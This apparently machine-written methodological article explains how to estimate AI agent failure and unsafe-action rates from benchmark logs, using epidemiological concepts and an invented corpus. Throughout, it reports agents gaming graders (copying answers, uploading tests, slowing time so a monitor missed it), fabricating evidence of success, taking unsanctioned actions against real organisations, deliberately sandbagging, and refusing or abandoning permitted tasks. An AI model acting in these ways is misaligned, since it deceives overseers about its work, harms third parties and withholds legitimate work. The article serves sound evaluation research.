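# Estimating how often AI agents fail from logged benchmark runs

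## What a failure rate measures and what a log of agent runs contains

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little help from a person. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of checking each result. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Published results usually give only the share of runs that passed. The software that hosts the runs can also record each one, and some prominent leaderboards now release these records with the scores.

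Researchers have begun to search the records for things that went wrong during a run, such as a deleted database or a refund that the company's rules forbid. They use what they find to build safety datasets and to estimate how common and how serious such failures are. A dataset mostly needs good examples, but an estimate depends on which runs were recorded, which of those were searched, and which failures the search could detect.

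### What a log holds

Running a model on a benchmark takes several pieces of software. The scaffold gives the model its tools and prompts and runs it in a loop, returning the result of each action before the model chooses the next. The harness hosts this setup and tracks the model's calls. The grader determines whether the run passed by running unit tests, comparing the answer with a stored one, or asking another language model to judge. A published score therefore measures the model and this software together, and the same model can score differently in another scaffold.

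A trajectory is the logged record of a single run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sorts a trajectory's contents into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts, including the task instructions and the scaffold's settings. During execution, the model repeatedly writes some text, often with visible reasoning, calls a tool and reads the result, until it finishes or hits a limit. This can take anywhere from a few steps to thousands. The outputs are the final submission and the grader's decision. In an airline customer-service benchmark, a complete trajectory would include the airline's policy document, the customer's messages, every database query with its result, any booking the agent changed, and the grader's decision.

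Logs also contain timestamps, token counts and error codes, according to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide written largely at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models. A set of logs can be too large to read entirely by hand. In one of the guide's examples, 40 cybersecurity tasks with ten attempts each produced 400 trajectories, and each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

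Even a detailed log may not answer a reader's question. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, treats information about what the agent was permitted to do as a separate kind of content that a logging tool may not capture. Without it, a reader may see that an agent deleted a file but be unable to tell whether the deletion broke a rule. Logs can also misattribute actions. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined 2,334 public trajectories from an airline benchmark and found that 68% of them listed the grader's actions as the agent's.

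### Four choices behind a failure rate

A failure rate is a fraction, and people who quote one often leave its numerator and denominator vague. For the rate to be meaningful, a researcher has to decide what counts as a failure, what unit to count, which units go into the denominator, and which population the rate should describe.

The word "failure" covers two different events. A task failure is a run that the grader marks as not solved. An unsafe action is a harmful or forbidden act during a run, whether or not the agent solved the task. *OSGuard* (2026) added safety constraints to computer tasks that an agent could already complete. The agent still reached the goal every time, but it broke at least one constraint in 37.8% of runs, all of which would have passed a grader that checked only the goal.

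A task failure can also be the safe choice. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary office requests with a hidden hazard, such as booking a meeting about an employee's poor performance on a calendar that the whole company can read. It sorted attempts into safe completion, unsafe, and deferral, where the agent stops and asks the user before doing any harm. A deferral leaves the task undone, but it may be what the user would want. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, separates task success from safety by sorting every run into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure.

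Task failure and unsafe action may still be correlated. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), also a robot benchmark, agents broke safety rules far more often in failed runs than in successful ones. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) found frequent violations in successful runs too. So a task-failure rate is a poor substitute for an unsafe-action rate, though the two are probably related.

The choice of unit can change a failure rate just as much, so the same runs can give several correct figures. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. That is 8.2% of runs, or 0.16 actions per run. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that the test covered seven models and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, both in a single run. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took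 the other 17, so it must have accounted for nine of the ten runs. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Unsanctioned actions therefore occurred in 21% of Mythos 5's runs, 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and none of the remaining 44. Two of the seven models, or 29%, took at least one such action.

An incident is an even looser unit. Lemieux and Abouzeid define it as one documented departure from a norm by one agent or one coordinated set of agents. The July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part, can therefore count as a single incident.

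When a benchmark repeats each task, researchers must also choose whether to count failed runs or failed tasks. Li and colleagues ran each of 110 tasks five times, and GPT-6 Astra, the safest of the four models they tested, committed at least one violation on 27.3% of the tasks. They point out that this figure is not the likelihood of an unsafe action. Thirty tasks had a violation, so the share of unsafe runs could be anywhere from 5.5%, if each of those tasks had one unsafe run, to 27.3%, if all five runs of each were unsafe. The ranking of models can also depend on how many runs must be safe for a task to count as safe. Gemini 3.8 Flash was safe on all five runs for 23.6% of tasks, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek was safe on at least one run for 51.8% of tasks, compared with 46.4% for Gemini.

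The denominator, "all runs", might mean the runs that someone started, finished, graded, or searched. Some collections have no usable denominator. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses three datasets with nearly 2,600 trajectories in total, and every one is a failed run. The datasets suit the study's purpose of locating the step where a run went wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often runs go wrong.

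The target population is the set of runs that the researcher wants the rate to describe. The Institute's 8.2% describes one hard challenge, with live internet access and the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off, and the Institute warned that the public does not get the models in that form. Li and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol usually failed, so their percentages describe a deliberately difficult set. *Wink* (2026) studied a very different population, coding agents in everyday use. It ran automatic classifiers over 42,920 trajectories from real user sessions and found misbehaviour in about 29%. That is a proper frequency claim, with a unit and a population, but it is not a rate of unsafe actions, because the most common kinds of misbehaviour were ignored instructions and failed tool calls.

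### An invented corpus

The worked examples from here on use one invented corpus whose true answers are known. A benchmark has 500 tasks, and an agent attempts each one 20 times, which gives 10,000 runs. The grader passes 6,000 and fails 4,000. A perfectly reliable reader then checks every trajectory and finds an unsafe action in 200.

| | Unsafe action | No unsafe action | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
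| Failed runs | 120 | 3,880 | 4,000 |
| Passed runs | 80 | 5,920 | 6,000 |
| All runs | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 200 unsafe runs, 40 are severe (for example, the agent destroys data that nobody can restore). The shape of the corpus is realistic. *TraceGraph* (2026) analyses a public release of 7,329 trajectories, made by running five models repeatedly on the same 427 tasks. The link between task failure and unsafe action is an assumption. It is consistent with the robot results above, but it may be weaker or stronger in a real corpus of software agents.

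The task-failure rate here is 40% and the unsafe-action rate is 2%. The unsafe-action rate is 3% among failed runs and 1.3% among passed runs. The 3% is easy to confuse with the share of unsafe runs that failed, which is 60% and comes from the same row. Severe actions occur in 0.4% of all runs, or 20% of the unsafe runs.

The table does not determine the rate of unsafe runs for each task. If the unsafe runs were concentrated in as few tasks as possible, they would all come from 10 tasks, or 2% of the benchmark. If no task had more than one, they would come from 200 tasks, or 40%. If every run had an independent 2% chance of being unsafe, about a third of the tasks would have at least one unsafe run, since 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

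### Terms from epidemiology

Epidemiologists have long had to count rare events from records that other people kept for other purposes, and their vocabulary fits agent logs well.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Case | A run that contains the failure under study | A run in which the agent wipes a customer's records without permission |
| Source population | The runs that gave rise to the cases | All 10,000 runs |
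| Control | A run chosen for comparison with the cases | A run from the same 10,000 with no unsafe action |
| Prevalence | The share of runs in a stated population that are cases | 200 ÷ 10,000 = 2% |
| Sensitivity | The share of true cases that a detector flags | A detector that flags 160 of the 200 unsafe runs has a sensitivity of 80% |
| Specificity | The share of non-cases that a detector leaves unflagged | A detector that leaves 9,310 of the 9,800 other runs unflagged has a specificity of 95% |
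| Odds ratio | The odds of a feature among cases divided by its odds among controls | For the feature "failed the task": (120 ÷ 80) ÷ (3,880 ÷ 5,920) ≈ 2.29 |

The odds ratio is the least intuitive of these. Odds are the number of runs with a feature divided by the number without it. Among the 200 unsafe runs, 120 failed and 80 passed, so the odds of failure are 1.5. Among the other 9,800 runs the odds are about 0.66, which gives an odds ratio of 2.29. When unsafe runs are rare, the odds ratio is close to the share of failed runs that were unsafe divided by the share of passed runs that were unsafe, which is easier to interpret. Here that is 3% divided by 1.33%, or 2.25.

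The odds ratio is popular because it stays about the same under a kind of sampling that distorts prevalence. Suppose a researcher takes all 200 unsafe runs and adds 200 safe ones drawn at random. Half of this sample is unsafe only because the researcher chose equal numbers. The odds ratio is still about 2.3, because roughly 79 of the 200 safe runs will have failed and 121 passed, the same proportions as in the full corpus. Epidemiologists call this design a case–control study. Researchers can use it to find what is associated with unsafe runs, but they need further information to estimate how common those runs are.

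### What outcome scores leave out

Kirgis and colleagues argue that people need to read an agent's trajectories as well as its benchmark score, because deciding to deploy an agent based on its score relies on a chain of inferences, and a pass or fail mark cannot confirm any of them.

Internal validity concerns whether a score reflects an agent's capability. Agents have inflated their scores by finding benchmark answers online and copying them, while missing tools and faulty graders deflate scores. External validity concerns whether that capability makes the agent useful in real work. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the code changes that had passed a well-known programming benchmark. The remaining threat, which they call safety evaluation, is that a capable agent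 may do harm that the correct final result conceals. One study they cite found policy violations in nearly 40% of the tasks that web agents had completed successfully. In another of their examples, a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code.

Their own case study used τ-Bench Airline, the customer-service benchmark, with 13 models. After reading trajectories and checking each task by hand, they judged 25 of its 50 tasks to be faulty or ambiguous. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. They then looked at sound tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

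In this corpus, the score doesn't depend on whether the passing runs were safe. If the 80 unsafe runs that passed were replaced with 80 safe runs that also passed, the score would still be 60%, however carefully it was computed.

One objection Kirgis and colleagues consider is that better benchmarks would remove the need to read logs. They reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. This seems right, but it only partly answers the objection. Once somebody has thought of checking for a deleted branch, a grader could do so as easily as it checks for a passing test, and *OSGuard* does something similar. Trajectories are still needed to detect harms that nobody thought of in advance and those that leave no trace in the final state, such as an agent opening and closing a private file.

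Another objection is that reading logs at scale means relying on language models as judges, which reintroduces the problem of unreliable measurement. Defenders of the method reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps, but their own figures are less reassuring. When they asked GPT-5 to pick out faulty airline tasks, it flagged 23 of the 25 they had identified by hand (92% sensitivity), but also 12 of the 25 sound ones (52% specificity). That may be good enough for drawing up a list for people to check, but counting the flagged tasks directly would have put the faulty share at 70% instead of 50%.

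### Whether something happens and how often

How much a weak judge matters depends on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to decide on their purpose first, because it sets the burden of proof. For some safety purposes, they say, a small number of identified incidents may be enough. Their example is a coding agent that deletes databases. Deletions are rare and easy to confirm by hand, so false alarms do little harm, and the evaluator should focus on missing as few real deletions as possible.

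This is an existence claim, meaning that the agent does this at least sometimes. One confirmed case establishes it, and no denominator is needed. That case can be enough to justify removing a permission or repairing a test environment, and it refutes any claim that the agent never does this. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathers public reports of AI systems acting against their users' or developers' intentions, presents its findings as "real-world proofs of existence".

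A count of confirmed incidents is not enough to establish how often they happen. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 13 incidents from Anthropic's published account of its model Mythos Preview and 7 from its account of Opus 4.7. This doesn't show that Mythos Preview misbehaves about twice as often, because the counts depend on how much each model ran, how closely anyone watched, and what Anthropic chose to publish. METR also says that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that nobody reported or caught. Lemieux and Abouzeid say that prevalence cannot be estimated from their own 18 incidents, and they quote a similar warning from OpenAI that its reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs".

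Readers still tend to infer one kind of claim from the other. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and for years the field relied on such anecdotes. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, counted all the signs, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting them. Summerfield and colleagues accept the use of examples but ask that each come with a count of how often the behaviour appeared and a clear description of the circumstances.

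The two kinds of claim also differ in what a reviewer can conclude from finding nothing. Severe actions occur in 40 of the corpus's 10,000 runs, so a reviewer who reads 100 runs chosen at random has about a two-in-three chance of finding none (0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67). One severe action would prove that the agent is capable of it, but 100 clean runs don't settle whether it is. They also provide almost no evidence about whether a new safeguard has halved the rate. A developer who wants to know that needs a frequency, and therefore needs to know how the runs under review came to be in the log.

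## Which runs reach a public log, and which recorded failures are not the agent's

A run passes through several stages before an outside researcher can read it. At each stage, somebody may leave it out or change its grade, usually for sensible reasons unrelated to estimating failure rates. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that tests agents on command-line tasks, is a good example because its maintainers publish their rules and corrections.

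### From a private run to a public record

Runs reach a public log only if someone submits them. Developers run Terminal-Bench with a software framework called Harbor, and the results they upload stay private by default, according to Terminal-Bench's *Run* page. An upload becomes public when its owner enters it for the leaderboard, according to Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard*. A developer whose agent did badly can choose not to enter it, and outsiders can't count the runs that stay private.

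Submitting only the best of a few runs has a small effect. Suppose an agent solves 60% of its attempts, and its developer runs the full set of five required attempts at each of 89 tasks three times, then submits the best set. If the runs are independent, the published pass rate will be about 2 points too high on average. Weak agents that never enter a leaderboard probably cause a larger distortion.

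Harbor also lets a submitter combine several uploads into one entry, and lists rerunning failed tasks as one use. This is harmless if the first attempts crashed, or if they stay in the entry. But if a submitter reran tasks that the agent had got wrong and left out the first attempts, the log would omit real failures.

Maintainers sometimes withdraw an entry after publishing it. *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes how Terminal-Bench's maintainers replaced the score of a leading agent, OB-1, with a footnote because its developer had set a 30-minute limit for every task. This gave OB-1 extra time on 75 tasks, most of which normally had a five-minute limit. OB-1 returned to the leaderboard after its developer resubmitted with the standard limits. In a later notice, the maintainers report removing OB-1 for storing encrypted solutions in its program, along with another agent,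 Pilot, whose setup had uploaded the tests for each task. They kept a third agent, ForgeCode, but changed the score to zero for runs in which it had downloaded a solution.

These remedies affect a failure rate in different ways. Removing an entry takes both its passes and its failures out of the log. Rescoring a run keeps it in the denominator and adds a failure, which a later reader could mistake for an ordinary unsuccessful attempt. Researchers also withdraw their own runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) dropped one τ-Bench scaffold from its analysis after finding from its logs that the scaffold contained examples from the benchmark itself.

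Terminal-Bench's maintainers check for cheating only among passing runs, using an AI judge that reads the trajectory of each one. This makes sense for a leaderboard, since an agent that cheats and still fails has not inflated its score, but it is much less helpful for studying failures. An agent that searched for the answer online and didn't find it gets the same zero as one that made an honest attempt, and the judge reads neither trajectory. Submitters must report the results of failed runs but have to supply trajectories only for passing ones, so some failed runs may appear in the log only as a grade.

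In the invented corpus, 120 of the 200 unsafe runs failed their task. A perfect judge that read only passing runs would find the other 80. Dividing those 80 by all 10,000 runs would give an unsafe-action rate of 0.8% instead of the actual 2%.

### Runs that never finish

Some runs end without a clean result because a server failed, the software crashed or time ran out. In *Terminal Bench 2.0*, the programmer Simon Willison (simonw, 2026) counted 10,947 runs in the public results for that version of the benchmark. Of these, 6,415 passed, 2,984 failed and 1,548 ended in an error. The failure rate is 41.4% if errors count as failures and 31.7% if they are left out.

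About 93% of the errors in that log were timeouts, which are hard to attribute. The agent may have been stuck, or the limit may have been too short for a sound approach. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that more than half of failed runs on a later version of the benchmark ended in a timeout. They also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the company's own scaffold than in Terminal-Bench's default one. Most of that gap closed when they allowed runs up to 32 times as long, so slowness caused many of the extra failures.

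Researchers treat interrupted runs differently. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) left 215 runs unscored after failures in the connection to the model and 108 after infrastructure cancellations, and replaced each with a continuation or a new run. It counted timeouts and out-of-memory crashes against the agent, and ended with 768 scored runs. *SkillsBench* (2026) gave a zero to every run without a result, which made little difference because there were only 78 of these among 9,396.

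Dropping crashed runs is riskier when a study measures unsafe actions, because the agent can cause the crash. An agent that deletes a system file or disables a network connection may leave the grader unable to run, so the most destructive runs could be discarded as "infrastructure errors". *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on managing servers, retries a run only if the fault occurs before the agent starts work, so that "an agent cannot earn a retry by breaking its own environment". An attempt that leaves the environment too damaged to grade gets a zero and stays in the record. Buchanan and colleagues filtered out about 27% of runs as infrastructure failures when they broke down their own results. It would be easy to miss a few agent-caused crashes among that many.

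### Worst-case bounds for missing runs

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to trace attrition in a set of agent runs. Attrition is the epidemiologists' term for the loss of subjects between the start of a study and its analysis. Zhao, Li and colleagues studied how command-line coding agents go wrong, using seven models in each of three scaffolds, or 21 configurations. About 71% of their runs came from an earlier public release, and they generated the rest.

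| Stage | Runs remaining | Runs lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planned (240 tasks × 21 configurations) | 5,040 | – |
| Completed normally | 3,843 | 1,197 |
| Completed, on the 89 tasks they kept | 1,794 | 2,049 |

The 89 tasks should have produced 1,869 runs, so 75 are missing. The other 151 tasks should have produced 3,171 runs, of which 2,049 finished and 1,122 did not. The 1,122 unfinished runs and the 75 missing runs add up to the 1,197 abnormal endings.

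However, these totals do not fit the stated selection rule. Zhao and colleagues write that they kept only tasks with all 21 trajectories available, which would leave no runs missing. A single task can account for at most 21 missing runs, so at least four of the 89 tasks must have had gaps. The researchers presumably accepted some tasks that were nearly complete.

Of the 1,794 runs, 1,184 failed and 610 succeeded, a failure rate of 66.0%. The simplest way to see how much the missing runs could matter is to assume the worst in each direction. With F failures, S successes and M missing runs, the true rate must lie between these two values:

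- lowest (every missing run succeeded): F ÷ (F + S + M) = 1,184 ÷ 1,869 ≈ 63.3%
- highest (every missing run failed): (F + M) ÷ (F + S + M) = 1,259 ÷ 1,869 ≈ 67.4%

The gap between the bounds always equals the share of runs that are missing, which is 4 points here. The failure rate seems more likely to be in the upper half of the range. If the missing runs were timeouts, most would have failed, but some would have passed because a grader can still check whatever the agent left behind. Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of timed-out runs passed. Applying that figure to the 75 missing runs gives a failure rate of 66.9%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the abnormal endings mainly to infrastructure. If that is the cause here, the missing runs may resemble the others, and the failure rate would be about 66.0%. The rate for these 89 tasks is reasonably secure under either explanation.

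The result for all 240 tasks is much less certain. The 1,794 outcomes in the final dataset give bounds of 23.5% and 87.9% for the 5,040 planned runs. Adding the outcomes of the 2,049 completed runs that the study set aside would bring the bounds much closer together, but the 1,197 unfinished runs would still leave a gap of nearly 24 points. The tasks the study kept also differ from the rest in at least one way, since 96% of the runs on them finished, compared with 65% on the others. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that dropping timeouts and incomplete runs may introduce bias. They mainly wanted to find the step at which a run goes wrong, which required complete trajectories.

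Attrition affects estimates of rare events more. Suppose the invented corpus lost 400 of its 10,000 runs at random, again 4%. About 192 of the remaining 9,600 would be unsafe, which is still 2%. But a researcher who didn't know the loss was random could only place the original rate between 1.9% and 5.9%. Unsafe actions could then be about three times as common as they appear, even though the same loss barely affects the task-failure rate.

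### Tasks added and retired by difficulty

Failure rates also depend on which tasks a benchmark's maintainers include. Terminal-Bench 3.0 introduced 74 tasks that its maintainers intended to be harder and more varied than the old ones. Anthropic's Fable 5, running in the same scaffold both times, failed 16.2% of runs on version 2.1 and 66.2% on version 3.0.

Retiring easy tasks has the same effect more gradually. In version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed eight tasks, two of them because they were "saturated", meaning every latest-generation model had solved them on all five attempts. A leaderboard has good reason to drop such tasks, since they no longer help tell models apart, but dropping them removes only passes. If an agent failed F of N runs and the maintainers remove K runs that all passed, the failure rate rises from F ÷ N to F ÷ (N − K).

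Suppose the agent in the invented corpus solved 100 of the 500 tasks on all 20 attempts. Retiring those tasks removes 2,000 passing runs and no failures, so the task-failure rate rises from 40% to 50% (4,000 ÷ 8,000). If the retired runs were as likely to be unsafe as other passing runs, retiring them would also remove about 27 of the 200 unsafe runs, and the unsafe-action rate would rise only from 2% to about 2.2%.

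Removing saturated tasks raised the failure rate only slightly in version 4.0, because only two of the 74 tasks were saturated. An agent that failed 66.2% of runs and always solved those two would fail 68.0% of runs on the other 72. Other changes in the same release pushed the rate down, including an eight-hour limit for every task and the removal of two tasks because of refusals. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* presents replacing saturated tasks with new ones as a permanent policy. Under such a policy, the failure rate could stay level for years while agents improved steadily.

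Researchers may also select tasks by difficulty after the runs are complete. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) studied where failures begin using only the 21 of 150 tasks that an agent had solved between two and six times in eight attempts. The failure rate on tasks chosen this way has to be between 25% and 75%, whatever the agent's overall failure rate, which was 32% in this case.

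### Failures caused by the benchmark

A run can be logged as a failure even though the agent did the task correctly. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had an unusually careful review before release, averaging three hours of human attention per task, according to *every benchmark is broken*, an audit posted on the forum LessWrong. Buchanan and colleagues still found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, some of which had more than one kind. In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. In 12, something the task depended on, such as a software package or a website, had changed since release. Eight had an unsuitable environment or too little time, memory or computing power.

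After version 2.1 repaired these defects, the average failure rate on the 28 tasks dropped from 65% to 52%, so about a fifth of their recorded failures disappeared. The average pass rate across agents rose on 17 of the tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on one. On polyglot-c-py, where the repair changed only the tests, it rose from 5% to 80%, and on four other tasks it went from 15% or less to more than 50%. Defects could also hide failures. In overfull-hbox, a broken setup had left the grader without a correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong ones, and the pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

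The ranking of agents changed less than their scores. Across 19 agents, scores rose by as much as 12 points and positions moved by up to three places. The rank correlation between the two versions was still 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). The two weakest agents scored slightly lower after the repairs. Buchanan and colleagues point out that 19 of the 28 tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks. The benchmark may therefore be at fault for a larger share of recorded failures among strong agents than among weak ones.

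Terminal-Bench is probably not unusual in having defective tasks. When the same audit method was tried on 34 tasks from a collection based on 29 other benchmarks, it found 12 that a manual review confirmed as defective. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cybersecurity test on which researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing missing software packages.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a task where a mistake in the prompt caused four of ten attempts to fail, and recommends excluding such results. Excluding all ten attempts would be safer, because removing only the failures would leave any passes on the same task in the data and make the agent look better than it is.

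Runs that should be excluded from the task-failure rate may still belong in the unsafe-action rate. Zhao and colleagues found that the root cause of 8.8% of failures was an obstacle in the environment, not a choice by the agent. But they found that agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, usually after the run could no longer succeed. An agent that does this on a broken task is still responsible for the fabrication, even though the benchmark caused the failed grade.

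### Refusals

Refusals also cause failures that do not reflect an inability to do the task. In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 trajectories from nine anonymised models, which had each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Staff read a sample of failed runs, then searched more widely for the patterns they had noticed.

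One model, B4, refused in about 30% of its 710 attempts. The first numerical sign of this was that many of its trajectories were about 800 messages long. In those, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it typically entered into the tool for submitting answers. All of these refusals would count as failures in a pass rate, but the Institute concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks it refused. For another model, B5, 31% of trajectories contained a warning that the request might violate the developer's usage policy.

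Three other models made an initial attempt and then gave up, for example by declaring the task impossible or asking the user for help. These cases are harder to classify, since better prompting might have kept the models working. The evidence for them is also weaker than for B4's refusals, which were plain from a simple keyword search. The Institute had a language model scan only a subset of the trajectories, then spot-checked the results without measuring the scanner's error rate.

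A task's wording alone can cause a refusal. The audit in *every benchmark is broken* found a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task whose mention of "stealing" a neural network's weights triggered OpenAI's content filter and kept the model from starting properly.

Refusals raise the task-failure rate but lower the unsafe-action rate, because an agent that never starts a task has little opportunity to do harm. If 3,000 of the invented corpus's 10,000 runs had been outright refusals, all 200 unsafe runs would have come from the other 7,000. The unsafe-action rate would then be 2% of all runs but 2.9% of the runs the agent attempted. A developer who expects users to meet the same refusals would want the first figure, while the second is a better starting point for someone worried about users who get around those refusals.

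## How searching for failures changes their apparent frequency

Few researchers can read a complete log of 10,000 trajectories, so most read only the failed runs, search for suspicious words, or ask a language model to pick out likely cases. Each of these methods finds some failures more easily than others, so the runs it returns rarely have the same share of failures as the log.

Epidemiologists call the finding and counting of cases "case ascertainment". A person with a disease appears in a register only if they see a doctor, get the right test and have the result reported, so registers tend to miss mild cases. Passive surveillance relies on these reports. In active surveillance, staff look for cases themselves, for example by reading hospital records, and usually find more in the same population. When a country starts screening healthy people for a cancer, recorded cases can rise sharply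 even if the disease has not become more common.

A standard example from genetics shows how large the distortion can be. When both parents carry the gene for a recessive disease, each child has a one-in-four chance of having the disease. A researcher who recruits families through an affected child misses the carrier couples whose children are all healthy. Among carrier couples with two children, at least one of them affected, 57% of the children have the disease, compared with 25% among the children of all carrier couples.

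Studying only the tasks on which an agent misbehaved at least once also raises the apparent failure rate. If unsafe runs occurred independently in the invented corpus, about a third of the tasks would have at least one. On those tasks, 6% of runs would be unsafe, compared with 2% across the whole corpus.

### The share of cases in a mined set

A mined set is a collection of runs that somebody has assembled by searching. Three quantities determine what share of it consists of cases:

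- p, the true prevalence in the log
- s1, the probability that the search includes a given case
- s0, the probability that the search includes a given non-case

From a log of N runs, the search will return about N·p·s1 cases and N·(1 − p)·s0 non-cases. Dividing the cases by the total gives

share of cases = p·s1 ÷ (p·s1 + (1 − p)·s0)

If s1 and s0 are equal, they cancel and the share of cases in the mined set is p, no matter how few runs the search returns. Otherwise, the odds of a case in the mined set are the true odds multiplied by s1 ÷ s0. The table applies the formula to the invented corpus, assuming that a keyword search returns 50 of the unsafe runs and 150 harmless ones. The judge has the same 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity as before.

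| Runs selected | Cases included (s1) | Non-cases included (s0) | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 200 (100%) | 9,800 (100%) | 2.0% |
| Failed runs only | 120 (60%) | 3,880 (39.6%) | 3.0% |
| Passed runs only | 80 (40%) | 5,920 (60.4%) | 1.3% |
| Keyword search | 50 (25%) | 150 (1.5%) | 25.0% |
| Judge | 160 (80%) | 490 (5%) | 24.6% |
| All cases and an equal number of controls | 200 (100%) | 200 (2.0%) | 50.0% |

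The keyword search and the judge produce nearly the same share of cases, although the judge finds more than three times as many. A high share therefore doesn't mean that a search found most of the failures. Reading only failed runs distorts the share much less, but it misses 80 unsafe runs. It would also miss all successful cheating, which occurs only in runs that the grader passed. Selecting runs can also create false associations between their features, a problem known as Berkson's bias.

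Someone who knows how the search worked can run the formula backwards:

p = share·s0 ÷ (share·s0 + (1 − share)·s1)

Estimating the rate in the wider pool of runs from the share requires only the ratio of s1 to s0, but without that ratio the share is very little help. *BenchShield* (2026), for example, counts 314 trajectories with reward hacking among 456, or 69%. Reward hacking means earning credit by exploiting a flaw in a task or its scoring instead of doing the task as intended. If trajectories with and without reward hacking were equally likely to be included, the rate in the wider pool would also be about 69%. If those with reward hacking were 20 times as likely to be included, the rate would be about 10%.

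### How METR assembled MALT

MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) is a dataset of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 tasks. METR built it to test monitors, which are language models that read transcripts and flag misbehaviour. Most of the tasks come from two METR suites, HCAST (largely software tasks) and RE-Bench (AI research engineering tasks). METR mainly wanted examples of reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). It counts ignoring explicit instructions about how to do a task as reward hacking.

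METR looked for reward hacking by investigating anomalous scores, searching for words such as "cheating", "hack" and "patch", and having models classify some transcripts. A person checked every reward-hacking run before METR included it. METR also looked for natural examples of sandbagging but found none, except some runs in which a model gave up early, possibly for an innocent reason. So it generated 1,505 runs by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag in various ways, and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the reasoning.

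These search methods miss different hacks. Looking for impossibly good scores can find hacks that worked, but not ones that failed. A keyword search works best when agents describe what they are doing in the expected words. In one run, an agent made time appear to pass a thousand times more slowly to the scoring program and called this a "performance trick" in a code comment. A monitor built on OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of zero.

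| Part of MALT | Runs |
|---|---|
| Natural runs with a labelled behaviour | 171 |
| Prompted runs | 1,505 |
| Benign runs that people reviewed | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign runs that nobody fully reviewed | 8,229 |
| Total | 10,919 |

METR reports 103 natural examples of reward hacking, but it counts labels, and five runs carry two each, so the examples come from 98 runs. Those runs make up 0.9% of the whole dataset, 1.0% of the unprompted runs, or 8.3% of the unprompted runs that people reviewed. None of these percentages is a usable rate, since METR warns that its sampling biases keep the frequency of labels from being "a meaningful measure of the base rate".

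Seven of the nine runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro contain reward hacking, compared with none of the 1,801 unprompted runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR evidently collected the two models' runs in very different ways. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI evaluations, reports that METR had previously seen Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploit test cases, so the absence of reward hacking in these runs can't mean that the model never cheats.

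### Cases among the unreviewed runs

METR expects about 6% of the 8,229 presumed benign labels to be wrong, or about 494 runs, which is nearly three times the 171 natural cases it confirmed. But a benign label counts as wrong if the run contains any labelled behaviour, including giving up early or reasoning about whether the task is a test. Comparing the 494 with the 98 reward-hacking runs would therefore be misleading.

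METR says it based the 6% on the reviewed runs. The figure appears to come from the 1,053 reviewed, unprompted runs by Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in its summary table, of which 65 (6.2%) had a labelled behaviour. Only 27 of those 65 involved reward hacking. If reward hacking were equally common in the unreviewed runs, about 211 of them would involve it, still more than twice the number METR found.

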